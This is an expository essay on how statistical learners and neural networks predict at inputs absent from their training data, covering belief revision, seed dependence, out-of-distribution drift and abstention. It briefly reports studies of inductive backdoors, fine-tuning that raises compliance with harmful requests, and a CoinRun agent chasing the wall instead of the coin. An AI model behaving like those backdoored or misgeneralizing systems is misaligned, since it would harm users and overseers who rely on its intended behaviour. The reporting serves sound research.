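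Kreps and Wilson had hoped for a more natural interpretation, in which a surprised player adopts the second most likely hypothesis about what the others are doing. They claimed that a single alternative hypothesis could always explain the beliefs in their equilibria, but *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987) gave a counterexample. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2023) proposed a kind of equilibrium that does not force "a single, arbitrary belief system" on the players.

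### Deciding which beliefs to give up

Logicians approach surprises by asking which old beliefs to drop. Makinson (2011) compares two operations in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*. Expansion adds the new information and keeps every old belief. Revision first removes enough old beliefs to make the new information consistent with the rest, then adds it. The two differ only when the new information contradicts what the person already believes. In that case, expansion leaves the person believing every statement and its negation.

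Makinson finds the same difference in conditional probability when the condition is logically possible but has probability zero. In that case, the counterpart of expansion gives every statement a probability of 100%, as Popper's system does for abnormal conditions, while the counterpart of revision gives an ordinary probability distribution.

Revision is more useful for prediction, but logic doesn't determine which beliefs to give up. Suppose a learner is certain that the dial never reaches 4, that its gauge is accurate, and that each click adds 20 points to the success rate. The gauge then reads 4. If the learner gives up only its belief that the dial never reaches 4, it should predict 80%. If it decides instead that the gauge is wrong and the dial is at 3, it should predict 60%. It could also give up both the limit on the dial and the 20-point rule, but then it has no prediction until it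 replaces them.

Makinson also describes a "screened" variant, in which conditioning on something too unbelievable to accept leaves all probabilities unchanged. A learner that used it for setting 4 would predict its overall probability of success, which is again the pooled 40%.

Makinson treats the choice between the main systems as a matter of policy rather than correctness. Learning theorists have asked which starting points make revision work. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) characterises the initial plausibility rankings of possibilities that are appropriate for two standard methods. Somebody therefore has to choose a suitable ranking as well as a method.

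Using reserve hypotheses for the dial has a further problem. Makinson distinguishes learning that something improbable is true from supposing it to explore the consequences. Only learning it is a reason to question our old probabilities. Ortoleva's decision maker likewise changes priors in response to news. A customer who asks what would happen at setting 4 hasn't given the learner any news about the machine, so the question shouldn't trigger a change of hypothesis. The learner is left with the main hypothesis, which may not contain a prediction for that setting.

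### None of the above

The reserve hypotheses discussed so far were all listed before the surprise, but the truth may be something nobody has thought of. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) explains why never having thought of a possibility differs from giving it probability zero. The question "Have you considered that the machine might jam?" gives us no information if we are already certain that it can't, but it might change our beliefs if a jam had never occurred to us.

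A catch-all hypothesis is meant to leave room for such possibilities. But Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "none of the above" doesn't determine that probability, because it covers both machines that always jam at setting 4 and machines that never fail there.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, build on the philosopher Abner Shimony's 1970 proposal to include a catch-all hypothesis without giving it a numerical prior. They also leave open the probability that the catch-all gives to the data. In their "vocal" version, both unknowns stay in the formulas as symbols. In their "silent" version, the learner states only probabilities that assume one of its explicit hypotheses is true. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, the learner separates it from the catch-all and gives it a prior, keeping the ratios between the old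 hypotheses' probabilities unchanged.

Their example shows why this is attractive. A food inspector tests dishes for salmonella and considers two hypotheses, a careful kitchen where 1% of dishes are infected and a careless one where 20% are. All five dishes test positive. The probability of this is 1 in 10 billion for the careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for the careless one, so the inspector should favour the careless kitchen by more than three million to one. But both probabilities are so small that the inspector thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test strips were contaminated, which would make every result positive. If the three hypotheses have equal priors, the probability of contamination given the same five results is 99.97%.

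The catch-all made no prediction about the dishes, but it left room for a hypothesis that did, and the old evidence then overwhelmingly supported that hypothesis.

Now suppose a learner's only explicit hypothesis about the dial is that the success rates are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. In the vocal version, its prediction at setting 4 is

(1 − w) × 80% + w × y,

where w is the catch-all's weight after the 300 trials and y is its success rate at setting 4. We know nothing about y. We don't know w either, even if the catch-all started with a prior of exactly 10%. The explicit hypothesis gave the exact sequence of 300 outcomes a probability of only about 1 in 10⁸⁰, as any hypothesis with this much randomness would, and the catch-all includes hypotheses under which that sequence was certain. So w could be anywhere from zero to nearly 1, and the prediction could be almost anything. In the silent version,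 the learner predicts 80% on the assumption that its hypothesis is true, and the customer still has to decide whether to believe that.

An engineer now points out that the machine might jam at setting 4. The learner can separate this hypothesis from the catch-all, but the old evidence doesn't help the way it helped the inspector, because a machine that jams only at setting 4 gives the 300 outcomes the same probability as one that never jams. The learner must decide for itself how plausible the jam is, like the two Bayesian learners who ended up at 60% and 20%.

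Keeping the old ratios seems to match what people do. Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann studied how people update their beliefs after unforeseen events and found no systematic departure from this rule when the new situation contained elements of the old one, though they report a contrast with cases where a complete change of regime was possible. However, according to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021), Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will merge with those of the true hypothesis. The paper offers a modified version that keeps a form of the guarantee but, as before, merging wouldn't settle the prediction at setting 4.

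### In defence of an explicit default

One could reply that a learner without an explicit default will usually return some number at setting 4 anyway, for reasons the customer can't see. If the designer writes down "40% where we have no data", the customer can at least see where the number came from and object that it ignores the trend.

Being able to revise a belief is valuable too. *Rationality of Belief* describes a graduate student who is certain of being among the world's best economists. After failing exams, the student updates by Bayes' rule and concludes that the professors aren't clever enough to recognise the student's talent. No evidence can change the student's certainty, because the alternative started with probability zero. In a forum answer, *Any posterior probability is valid in this case*, Ben accepts that after an event of probability zero every new belief is equally coherent,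 and calls this a "feature" because it lets a Bayesian abandon a bad model.

The standard objection to changing priors in this way is that a bookmaker who knows how someone will change their priors can sell them a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, answers that such losses are small for a person who almost always follows Bayes' rule and rarely changes models.

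This defence works best if somebody will eventually try setting 4. The textbook section *Probabilistic Learning* suggests asking experts for imaginary counts instead of probabilities, to show how confident they are. Experts who offer 2 successes in 3 trials, 20 in 30 and 2,000 in 3,000 all predict 67% at setting 4. After ten real failures, their predictions would be 15%, 50% and 66%. The number of imaginary trials had no effect on the first prediction, but it determines how quickly real results can change it. The third expert's default is as explicit as the first's, but a customer whose machine jams would lose a great deal of money before that default changed much.

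## What do trained neural networks do at inputs outside their training data?

A neural network trained on the 300 trials would return a success rate at setting 4. The training loss doesn't determine that number, so we have to look at how the network works.

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and usually outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss. The random seed is an arbitrary number that determines the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples.

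### The random seed as a hidden choice

The 100 small networks in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* were trained on data where the outcome was always 0 at input 0 and always 1 at input 1. The networks differed only in their seeds. All of them predicted well at 0 and 1, but their predictions in between varied widely. The paper attributes this to the lack of support between 0 and 1, where p(y|x) is undefined and the networks therefore have no correct distribution to approximate.

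The predictions became much more alike when the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs. With noise, every input between 0 and 1 is possible, so p(y|x) is defined there. An input of 0.4 is four standard deviations from 0 and six from 1, so it is about 22,000 times likelier to have started as a 0 than as a 1. Only about one input in 32,000 falls between 0.4 and 0.6, but the networks trained on batches of 1,024 examples, so one would appear about every 30 batches.

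The noise made the networks agree by adding the assumption that an input of 0.4 is a distorted 0. If the inputs were instead positions on a machine's dial, and the machine did something unusual at 0.4, the networks would agree on a wrong prediction. Engression and the perturbation methods for language models also depend on assumptions about noise.

A network's design can also extend what it learned to new inputs. If the design ensures that moving an image sideways never changes the output, the network will give a shifted training image the same output as the original, even if no training image had that position. For this reason, *Bayes' Power* counts an input as supported if it differs from the training data only in ways that, by design, don't affect the network's output.

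In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues studied how arbitrary choices like the seed affect networks built for practical use. They compared networks that did equally well on the usual test, held-out examples from the same source as the training data. They then gave the networks stress tests, such as comparing accuracy across skin types, adding noise to images, or changing one input detail that shouldn't affect the output. Networks that differed only in their seeds gave different results on these tests in every application studied, including medical imaging and language processing.

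This differs from a more familiar kind of failure. In one case D'Amour and colleagues cite, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged to be cancerous, and a network learned to rely on the ink. The ink did help predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a network with another seed would probably have the same fault. When results vary with the seed, by contrast, the data don't distinguish a good rule from a bad one, so developers may be able to impose the good rule without losing accuracy on held-out examples. D'Amour and colleagues compare this situation to a lack of what epidemiologists call positivity.

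Later work found similar effects in language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the next-token predictions of language models trained from different random seeds differed during training. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly came together again. Larger models came together again faster, and small ones never did. The models also agreed more on frequent tokens than on rare ones, which fits the loss formula, since mistakes on rare inputs add little to the loss.

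The result of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, also depends on the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how often models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary data. In the most extreme case, one small model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Every fine-tuned model scored worse than its original, by an amount that depended on the seed.

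*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes a network's starting weights as a possible "function prior", whose influence depends on whether training erases it. At inputs well inside the support, the data can correct for poor starting weights. At setting 4, the network may keep part of the function that its random starting weights produced.

### Averaging over many networks

Ordinary training produces one of the many networks that fit the training data. A Bayesian neural network puts a prior on the weights and averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that this averaging can seriously harm predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Many researchers had expected it to help, because averaging networks whose predictions differ on those inputs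 should give an uncertain prediction.

On ordinary test images from a standard collection, a Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one. On heavily pixelated versions of such images, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the conventional network. In another test, on handwritten digits with added fog or changed brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while a group of ten conventional networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

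This can happen with the digits because pixels near the edge of the image are black, with a value of zero, in every training example. The first-layer weights for these pixels are always multiplied by zero, so they have no effect on the loss. If the prior treats each weight as independent, the posterior for these weights is the same as the prior, just as the trials could not change the belief about setting 4. Conventional training adds a penalty on large weights, which pushes these weights to zero.

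Suppose the edge pixels light up in a new image. They have no effect on a conventional network, but in the Bayesian network each one contributes a random amount. With 100 such pixels at a brightness of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for each weight, their total contribution to a unit has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over networks would cancel these contributions if the units only added up their inputs, but a unit that replaces negative totals with zero would output about 0.4 on average, even if its other inputs were zero.

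Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever the training inputs have a fixed linear relationship. Suppose two sensors always gave equal readings in training, and their weights are w₁ and w₂. The data can determine the sum w₁ + w₂, but not the difference. If the sum is 1 and the sensors now read 3 and 1, their contribution is

3w₁ + w₂ = 2 + (w₁ − w₂).

The penalty makes the two weights equal, so a conventional network gets 2. The Bayesian network averages over the prior's whole range of differences.

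Their remedy is a prior based on the training inputs but not the outcomes. In any direction, the prior variance of the first-layer weights is a tiny constant plus a multiple of the inputs' variance in that direction. The two sensor readings never differed in training, so the prior gives nearly all its probability to weights under which their difference has almost no effect. This prior greatly improved the Bayesian networks' accuracy on many kinds of corrupted images, but Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not entirely solve the problem. On images with altered contrast, for example, the Bayesian network still did worse than the conventional one.

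Using either the new prior or the conventional penalty means assuming that whatever never varied in training is irrelevant. That is sensible for stray light at the edge of an image of a digit, but riskier for Plaut's coffee robot, which trained at a counter that never held a vase. If one of the robot's inputs indicates whether a vase is present, that input was always zero in training, and a robot whose network ignores it may knock the vase over. Conventional networks' usual robustness to corrupted images also depends on the penalty. Without it, according to Izmailov and colleagues, the unused weights stay at their starting values, which are set by the random seed.

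### Drifting towards a constant

A neural network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can be more predictable than random seeds and unused weights make it look. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that when the input consists of many numbers, as an image does, a network's predictions often move towards a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a network that sorts images into classes is the share of training images in each class.

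They tested this on eight image and text datasets. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a second, simpler model to tell those inputs apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the first network's predictions generally came to the constant.

Their explanation is that the weights in later layers respond strongly only to the kinds of patterns that occur in training. An unfamiliar input contains fewer of these patterns, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which are the same for every input and in trained networks tend to add up to roughly the best constant prediction. Measurements inside two image networks and a theoretical analysis of simplified networks supported both parts of this account.

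This behaviour is in effect a default that nobody specified. A network that behaved like this on the dial would drift towards the pooled success rate of 40%. Whether this is cautious depends on the training objective. In one of their experiments, a network predicted the reward for naming each of ten classes, with 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that drifts to the averages will decline. An ordinary classifier has no option to decline, so it still names a class when it drifts to the class shares.

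Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network, and could not say in general when the drift is reliable. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) narrows the drift's scope. A classifier's outputs are probabilities, so they can't grow without limit, and many designs also rescale the signals between layers. Networks without these restrictions that predict a quantity tend to continue the last straight piece of their fitted curve. On the dial, such a network might predict 80% at setting 4 and 120% at setting 6. *Exactness at Inference* considers the drift to a constant more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible mid-range success rate such as 40% attracts less suspicion than an impossible one such as 120%.

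### Two rules that fit the same examples

Researchers can find out what a network's built-in bias favours by training it on data that fit two rules and seeing which rule it follows when the two conflict. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, did this with an artificial language defined by two rules: each string has equally many a's and b's, and no a comes after a b, as in aabb. They then had networks complete strings such as abaa, which already break the second rule and so have probability zero in the language. A completion can still satisfy the first rule by adding enough b's.

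The networks were transformers, the design behind most current language models. They obeyed the matching rule in 43.7% of their completions, averaged over 20 seeds, whereas untrained networks never did. Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks with an extra objective that rewarded either following or breaking the rule on the broken strings. All the networks reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings, but they behaved very differently on the broken ones. This confirms in practice that the loss doesn't determine how a network completes broken strings, so they attribute the 43.7% to the bias of the network and its training.

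That bias depends on the design. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) compared five designs on six artificial languages. In one language, every string starts with b and contains an even number of a's. When given strings that wrongly started with a, LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, still produced an even number of a's 86% of the time. Transformers did so 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance, even though the two designs had almost the same test loss. The transformers also often broke the rule on valid strings, so unfamiliar inputs don't fully explain their failure. Transformers did best on the more complex languages.

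*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* also found that architecture can affect how much the seed matters. Its training data fit both a counting rule and a nested-structure rule. LSTMs consistently learned the nested rule, while transformers learned different rules depending on their seeds and training settings.

Another experiment used group operations, which combine any two elements of a set into a third, as when we add hours on a clock. Researchers chose two operations on the same 120 elements that give the same result for 7,920 of the 14,400 possible pairs, or 55%. They trained 100 small networks on exactly those pairs, then tested them on the rest. The networks differed only in their starting weights. About 90 learned neither operation in full, about four learned one and about six learned the other.

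With a pair of smaller groups, 6.5% of 10,000 networks learned one operation and 0.5% learned the other. For a third pair, some networks learned the operation in which the order of the elements doesn't matter, which seems simpler, and none learned the other. But the researchers could not find a measure of a group's complexity that always predicted which operation more networks would learn. Networks that had learned the more commonly learned operation tended to have smaller weights and a lower training loss, though many networks that had learned neither also had a low loss.

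Mészáros and colleagues propose that in such cases a network ought to follow a prior inspired by Solomonoff's, under which a learner extends the simplest rules that fit its training data. They also observed that a transformer learning the language of matching a's and b's learned the easier rule before the other. Extending the simplest rules is a reasonable norm if we already know which description of the rules to use, but the earlier difficulty with "yes" and "yo" also applies to it. The similar shares for the first pair of groups also suggest that, even if networks do prefer simplicity, the random seed can decide between closely matched rules.

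### Do language models have a clear support?

Inputs with probability zero are easy to identify in an artificial language, but much harder to identify for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Mészáros and colleagues write that for complex real data, "even defining what is out-of-distribution is not obvious", and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) says that the boundary "became blurry" when models began training on broad collections of text.

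Absence from the training text is a poor criterion for whether a prompt lies outside the training distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, and a training text of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ of them. Nearly every long prompt is therefore new, including many that models handle easily. Asking whether the process that generated the training text could have produced the prompt is little better, because a person could have typed almost anything on a web page. Hardly any prompt would then lie outside the distribution's support, and a string of random symbols would count as supported just as an ordinary question does.

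Zero-probability inputs are a problem for dials and small networks, and rare prompts pose a similar one for language models, even if every string has positive probability. Only one predictive distribution then attains the minimum loss exactly, but Reizinger and colleagues show that a model can come extremely close to the minimum and still behave very differently on rare prompts. Suppose one in a million training inputs is a certain kind of prompt, and the model's predictions there are wrong by a divergence of 5, which is a huge error. The expected loss rises by only 0.000005. Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can be as close as we like to one that learns new tasks from examples in its prompt, and still lack this ability for some long prompts.

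*Bayes' Power* found a gradual change of this kind in small transformers. On likely data, their predictions were close to the correct Bayesian ones. The predictions deteriorated as the data became less likely, and the transformers were roughly copying the nearest example well before the probability of the data reached zero.

Researchers can create a sharp boundary between inputs inside and outside the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model from scratch on stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain essentially no typing errors, and then tested the model on stories with typing errors added. The model processed text one character at a time, so an error couldn't also change how the text was split into tokens.

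For models in general use, more than the inputs may change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that broad training makes many topics familiar, but a model can still fail when the task's rules, the tools it uses or the policy it should follow change. A model can look robust because a test resembles its training data. Its own actions can also affect which inputs it receives next.

### Tags and flags that never changed in training

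Fine-tuning data often have clear gaps even if the original training data don't. Researchers have used such gaps to study large language models that already follow instructions. In one experiment, each prompt contained a tag specifying the language of the reply. During fine-tuning, the tag always specified English and the replies were always in English, so the examples fit both the rule "follow the tag" and the rule "always use English". The model had followed the tag before fine-tuning, but afterwards it tended to reply in English even when the tag specified Spanish.

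The researchers found the same pattern with flags. A prompt might ask for childish writing if a number was below 0.9 and for academic writing otherwise, but the number was below 0.9 in every fine-tuning example. After fine-tuning, the models usually wrote childishly even when the number was above 0.9. Adding unrelated instruction-following examples to the fine-tuning data did not prevent this.

Small changes could reverse the result:

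| During fine-tuning | In the test | What the model did in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tag always English | Tag says Spanish | Replied in English |
| Tag always Spanish | Tag says English | Followed the tag |
| Tag English, French or German | Tag says Spanish | Followed the tag |
| Tag English, British English or Scottish English | Tag says Spanish | Replied in English |
| Asked to mention elephants | Asked to mention cats | Followed the request |
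| Asked to mention plants | Asked to mention animals | Mentioned plants |

Some of these results make sense in hindsight, since a model that must tell English, French and German tags apart has to keep reading the tag. It is less clear why the results for plants and animals should differ from those for elephants and cats, and the researchers doubted that any short theory would explain all the cases.

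The penalty on large weights may be part of the explanation. A flag that never changes is like a pixel that is always black. Suppose a simple model outputs a + b × flag, where a and b are weights that start at 10 and −10. It then outputs 10 when the flag is 0 and 0 when the flag is 1. Further training uses only flag 0, where the correct output is still 10. The loss doesn't depend on b, so a slight penalty shrinks b towards zero, and the model ends up outputting about 10 for both flag values.

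If we swap the flag's labels, training uses only flag 1, and the same starting behaviour requires a = 0 and b = 10. The loss now fixes only the sum, a + b = 10, and a penalty on the squares of the weights is smallest when both are 5. The output at flag 0, which training left out, is then about 5, even though we changed only the labels. Language models are much more complicated, but the example shows how a harmless change of format can affect an untested case.

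A penalty can't be the full explanation. It should also weaken other abilities that the fine-tuning examples didn't use, but after most of the runs the researchers checked, the models still solved hard mathematical problems about as well as before.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model on 208 examples in which it answered requests for a bird species with names from the 19th century. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century in other conversations, for instance by saying that there were 38 US states. The examples fit both "speak as a 19th-century person" and "do so only when someone asks about birds", so the likelihoods don't distinguish the two rules. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model's prior favors the broader rule because its original training text contains many 19th-century speakers but nobody who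 speaks that way only about birds.

If they are right, some of what looks like a built-in bias comes from earlier data. That could make it more trustworthy than the bias of a small network with random starting weights, provided the earlier data are relevant to the new case. But the predictions can still depend on the random seed. In another of their experiments, a model had to work out a code in which a number hidden in a string identified a US president. With some seeds it learned to perfectly identify presidents missing from the fine-tuning data, while with others it stayed near chance, even though the training loss was similar.

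### How predictable is the bias?

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested several ways of forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three language models to show one trait at a time, such as cooperation or a taste for risk, and measured the change in 23 other traits. Some changes were unwelcome. For example, training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

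The next table shows how well each forecast ranked the changes. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the observed changes |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait, without fine-tuning | 0.58 |
| The average change from fine-tuning the model on other traits | 0.58 |
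| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic | up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |

The correlation of 0.71 is good evidence that these models share a bias. They include a small model, the same model before instruction training, and a much larger model from another developer. But this forecast requires running the experiment on other models first. Forecasts reasoned from a description of the training were far worse, and Hunter and colleagues conclude that "generalization remains hard to predict". They used only one seed for each run, so they can't say how much of the remaining error is due to the seed. They also didn't choose test questions that had probability zero in training, so the results concern unfamiliar inputs more generally.

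Anyone can find out what a trained network predicts at a given input by running it, which takes only a moment at setting 4. Nobody can try every prompt on a language model, so developers need regularities like those Kang and colleagues found. These are most useful if they hold across random seeds, network designs and prompt wordings. The evidence is fairly strong for broad tendencies but weak for individual cases like the plants and the elephants.

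We can also know what a network will predict without knowing whether the prediction is right. Suppose the experimenter trains 100 networks with different seeds, and their outputs at setting 4 range from 5% to 95%. A customer should trust none of them. If all 100 return 80%, the customer learns that the seed made no difference. But the networks share a design and were trained on the same 300 trials, and a jam at setting 4 would make them all wrong.

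## What can a learner do if it declines to fill the gap?

Most of the learners described so far return a single number at setting 4, although no trial supports it. A learner could instead report every success rate that fits the data, refuse to answer until somebody helps, or act as if the worst plausible hypothesis were true.

### Reporting every answer that fits

Econometricians call a quantity partially identified if the data and assumptions rule out some of its possible values but leave more than one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends reporting all the remaining values, and criticises scientists who pick one of the remaining hypotheses because it is simple.

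For example, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports that 67.1% of households responded to a major US labour survey in July 2025. Suppose 60% of the people in those households have a job. They make up about 40% of everyone in the sample, and the 33% who didn't respond could all have jobs or all lack them. Without further assumptions, we can say only that the employment rate is between 40% and 73%, however many households the survey contacts. Election polls often have response rates below 2%, which leaves a range at least 98 percentage points wide. Setting 4 is like a survey that nobody answered, so its range is 0% to 100%.

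Assumptions narrow the range, but Manski warns that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained". For example, more people will believe that setting 4 does at least as well as setting 3 than will believe that the rates lie on a straight line, but only the straight-line assumption gives a single answer.

Bayesians can do something similar with imprecise probability, which represents beliefs by a set of probability distributions. The learner updates each distribution by Bayes' rule and reports the range of the resulting predictions. The pseudocount formula gives a simple version, much like one the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1996. We use two imaginary trials but let their success rate be anything from 0% to 100%. After s successes in n real trials, the predictions run from s/(n + 2) to (s + 2)/(n + 2). The range is 58.8% to 60.8% at setting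 3, not counting sampling error, and 0% to 100% at setting 4. Ten failures at setting 4 would narrow its range to 0% to 17%. We still had to choose the number of imaginary trials. If the set allowed any number, the range would stay at 0% to 100% at every setting, however much data we collected.

A customer can make a decision using a range instead of a single prediction, although a common complaint is that such ranges are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran made this complaint in 1977 about an early method he had helped to propose. For example, the earlier customer gains $3 from a success at setting 4 and loses $2 from a failure. A customer who wants the best worst case leaves the machine off, because using it could lose $2 per trial. Manski favours minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best choice. Using the machine falls $2 short if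 it always fails, and leaving it off falls $3 short if it always succeeds, so a customer following this rule uses the machine. If the customer can divide the time, running the machine for 60% of it gives the smallest maximum shortfall, $1.20.

The two rules give opposite advice, so the customer still has to choose between them. Both also require the customer to list the possible outcomes beforehand, which is why Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory deals with "known unknowns". Neither calculation includes the possibility that setting 4 starts a fire, which would matter more than any outcome they do include.

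### Saying "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a learner that may decline to predict, but only a limited number of times. It starts with a class of possible rules that contains the true one. Inputs then arrive in any order, even one chosen to make learning hard. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction or outputs "I don't know" and then observes the outcome. With high probability, every prediction must be accurate to within a chosen margin.

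In one of the paper's examples, the cost of a road is a weighted sum of three features, and the learner doesn't know the weights. It has seen that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A road with (0, 1, 1) must therefore cost 2, although the learner has never seen one. A road with (0, 0, 1) could cost anything, so the learner outputs "I don't know". An ordinary regression would return a number for both.

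We can apply this to the version of the dial where each setting always succeeds or always fails. If the class contains all 16 rules, two remain after successes at settings 1, 2 and 3. They disagree about setting 4, so the learner outputs "I don't know". If the class contains only "always yes" and "always no", the learner predicts yes at setting 4 after a single success at setting 1, and it will be wrong if the machine jams there.

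A large class can require a huge number of refusals. Suppose the outcome is yes only if certain features out of 40 are all present, and the learner doesn't know which. A learner that guesses "no" when uncertain makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" about a million times. Random outcomes also add to the number of refusals. To estimate one success rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the bound that Li and colleagues use requires 185 trials.

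Their learner sees the outcome each time it declines. At setting 4, somebody would have to turn the dial.

### Refusing without learning the outcomes

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that receives n training inputs with yes-or-no outcomes and n test inputs without outcomes. The test inputs can come from any distribution. The true rule must be the same in training and testing, and it must belong to a known class with finite VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way.

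Their algorithm first picks a rule that fits the training data. It then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees on many test inputs. It refuses to answer wherever the two disagree and repeats the search until no such rule remains.

Suppose every training position on a smooth dial was between 1 and 3 and led to success, and the class contains the rules "success up to some position, failure beyond it". The algorithm might start with "success everywhere", but "failure beyond 3" fits the training data equally well. If many test inputs lie beyond 3, the algorithm abstains there.

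With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that the learner answers wrongly is at most 2ε, and the share of inputs from the training distribution that it refuses is at most ε, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

The class in our example has d = 1. With n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, ε is about 3.2%, so errors are at most 6.3% of all test inputs, including those the learner refuses. If it answered only a tenth of the test inputs, more than half of its answers could be wrong.

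The guarantee limits the refusal rate to ε only on inputs from the training distribution. On test inputs, the limit is ε plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A customer who always uses positions beyond 3 could therefore have every input refused. The guarantee still stops the learner from gaining accuracy by refusing familiar inputs too, though it doesn't make position 4 predictable.

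The learner needs to see the test inputs because an adversary who finds one mistake can submit that input repeatedly. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with proving that unlabelled test inputs are necessary for guarantees this general. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A version of their method refused mostly capitals and was highly accurate on the letters it did classify.

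The result is much weaker when outcomes are random. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below roughly √η. On the original dial, even the best yes-or-no predictions are wrong in a third of trials, so the guarantee would be of little use.

### Asking somebody who knows

Plaut argues that better generalisation can't settle some unfamiliar cases, such as the coffee robot's first encounter with a vase. Any fixed rule would be wrong for some owners.

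In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Nothing in its training had distinguished getting the coin from going to the wall.

Trial and error won't help if a mistake is permanent. Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't find out which is which without risking the bad one, so Plaut proposes that it ask a mentor.

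Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse this mathematically. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the agent's overall chance of survival. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

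They assume that advice carries over between similar inputs. Using the mentor's action for input x′ at input x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some fixed L. Even so, they prove that if the agent asks the mentor on a share of steps that shrinks to zero, its regret can approach 1 in the worst case.

The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, and the agent asks the mentor in only a few sections. It guesses wrong about half a million times. Each wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent's chance of surviving all million steps is about 4 in a million, while the mentor would certainly have survived.

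The result improves if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a sufficiently simple class that the agent knows. The agent can then run a standard learning algorithm. It asks the mentor for help whenever the current input is far from every input where it has seen the mentor take the action the algorithm proposes, and occasionally at random. Both its regret and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero as the number of steps grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings.

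The need for help may fade very slowly. If each input consists of k numbers, the upper bound on the share of steps at which the agent asks a question shrinks as T^(−1/(4k + 2)), where T is the number of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. After a million steps, this factor is 10% for k = 1 but 72% for k = 10. Halving it for k = 10 would take about four trillion times as many steps. An agent may need less help in practice, since this is only an upper bound.

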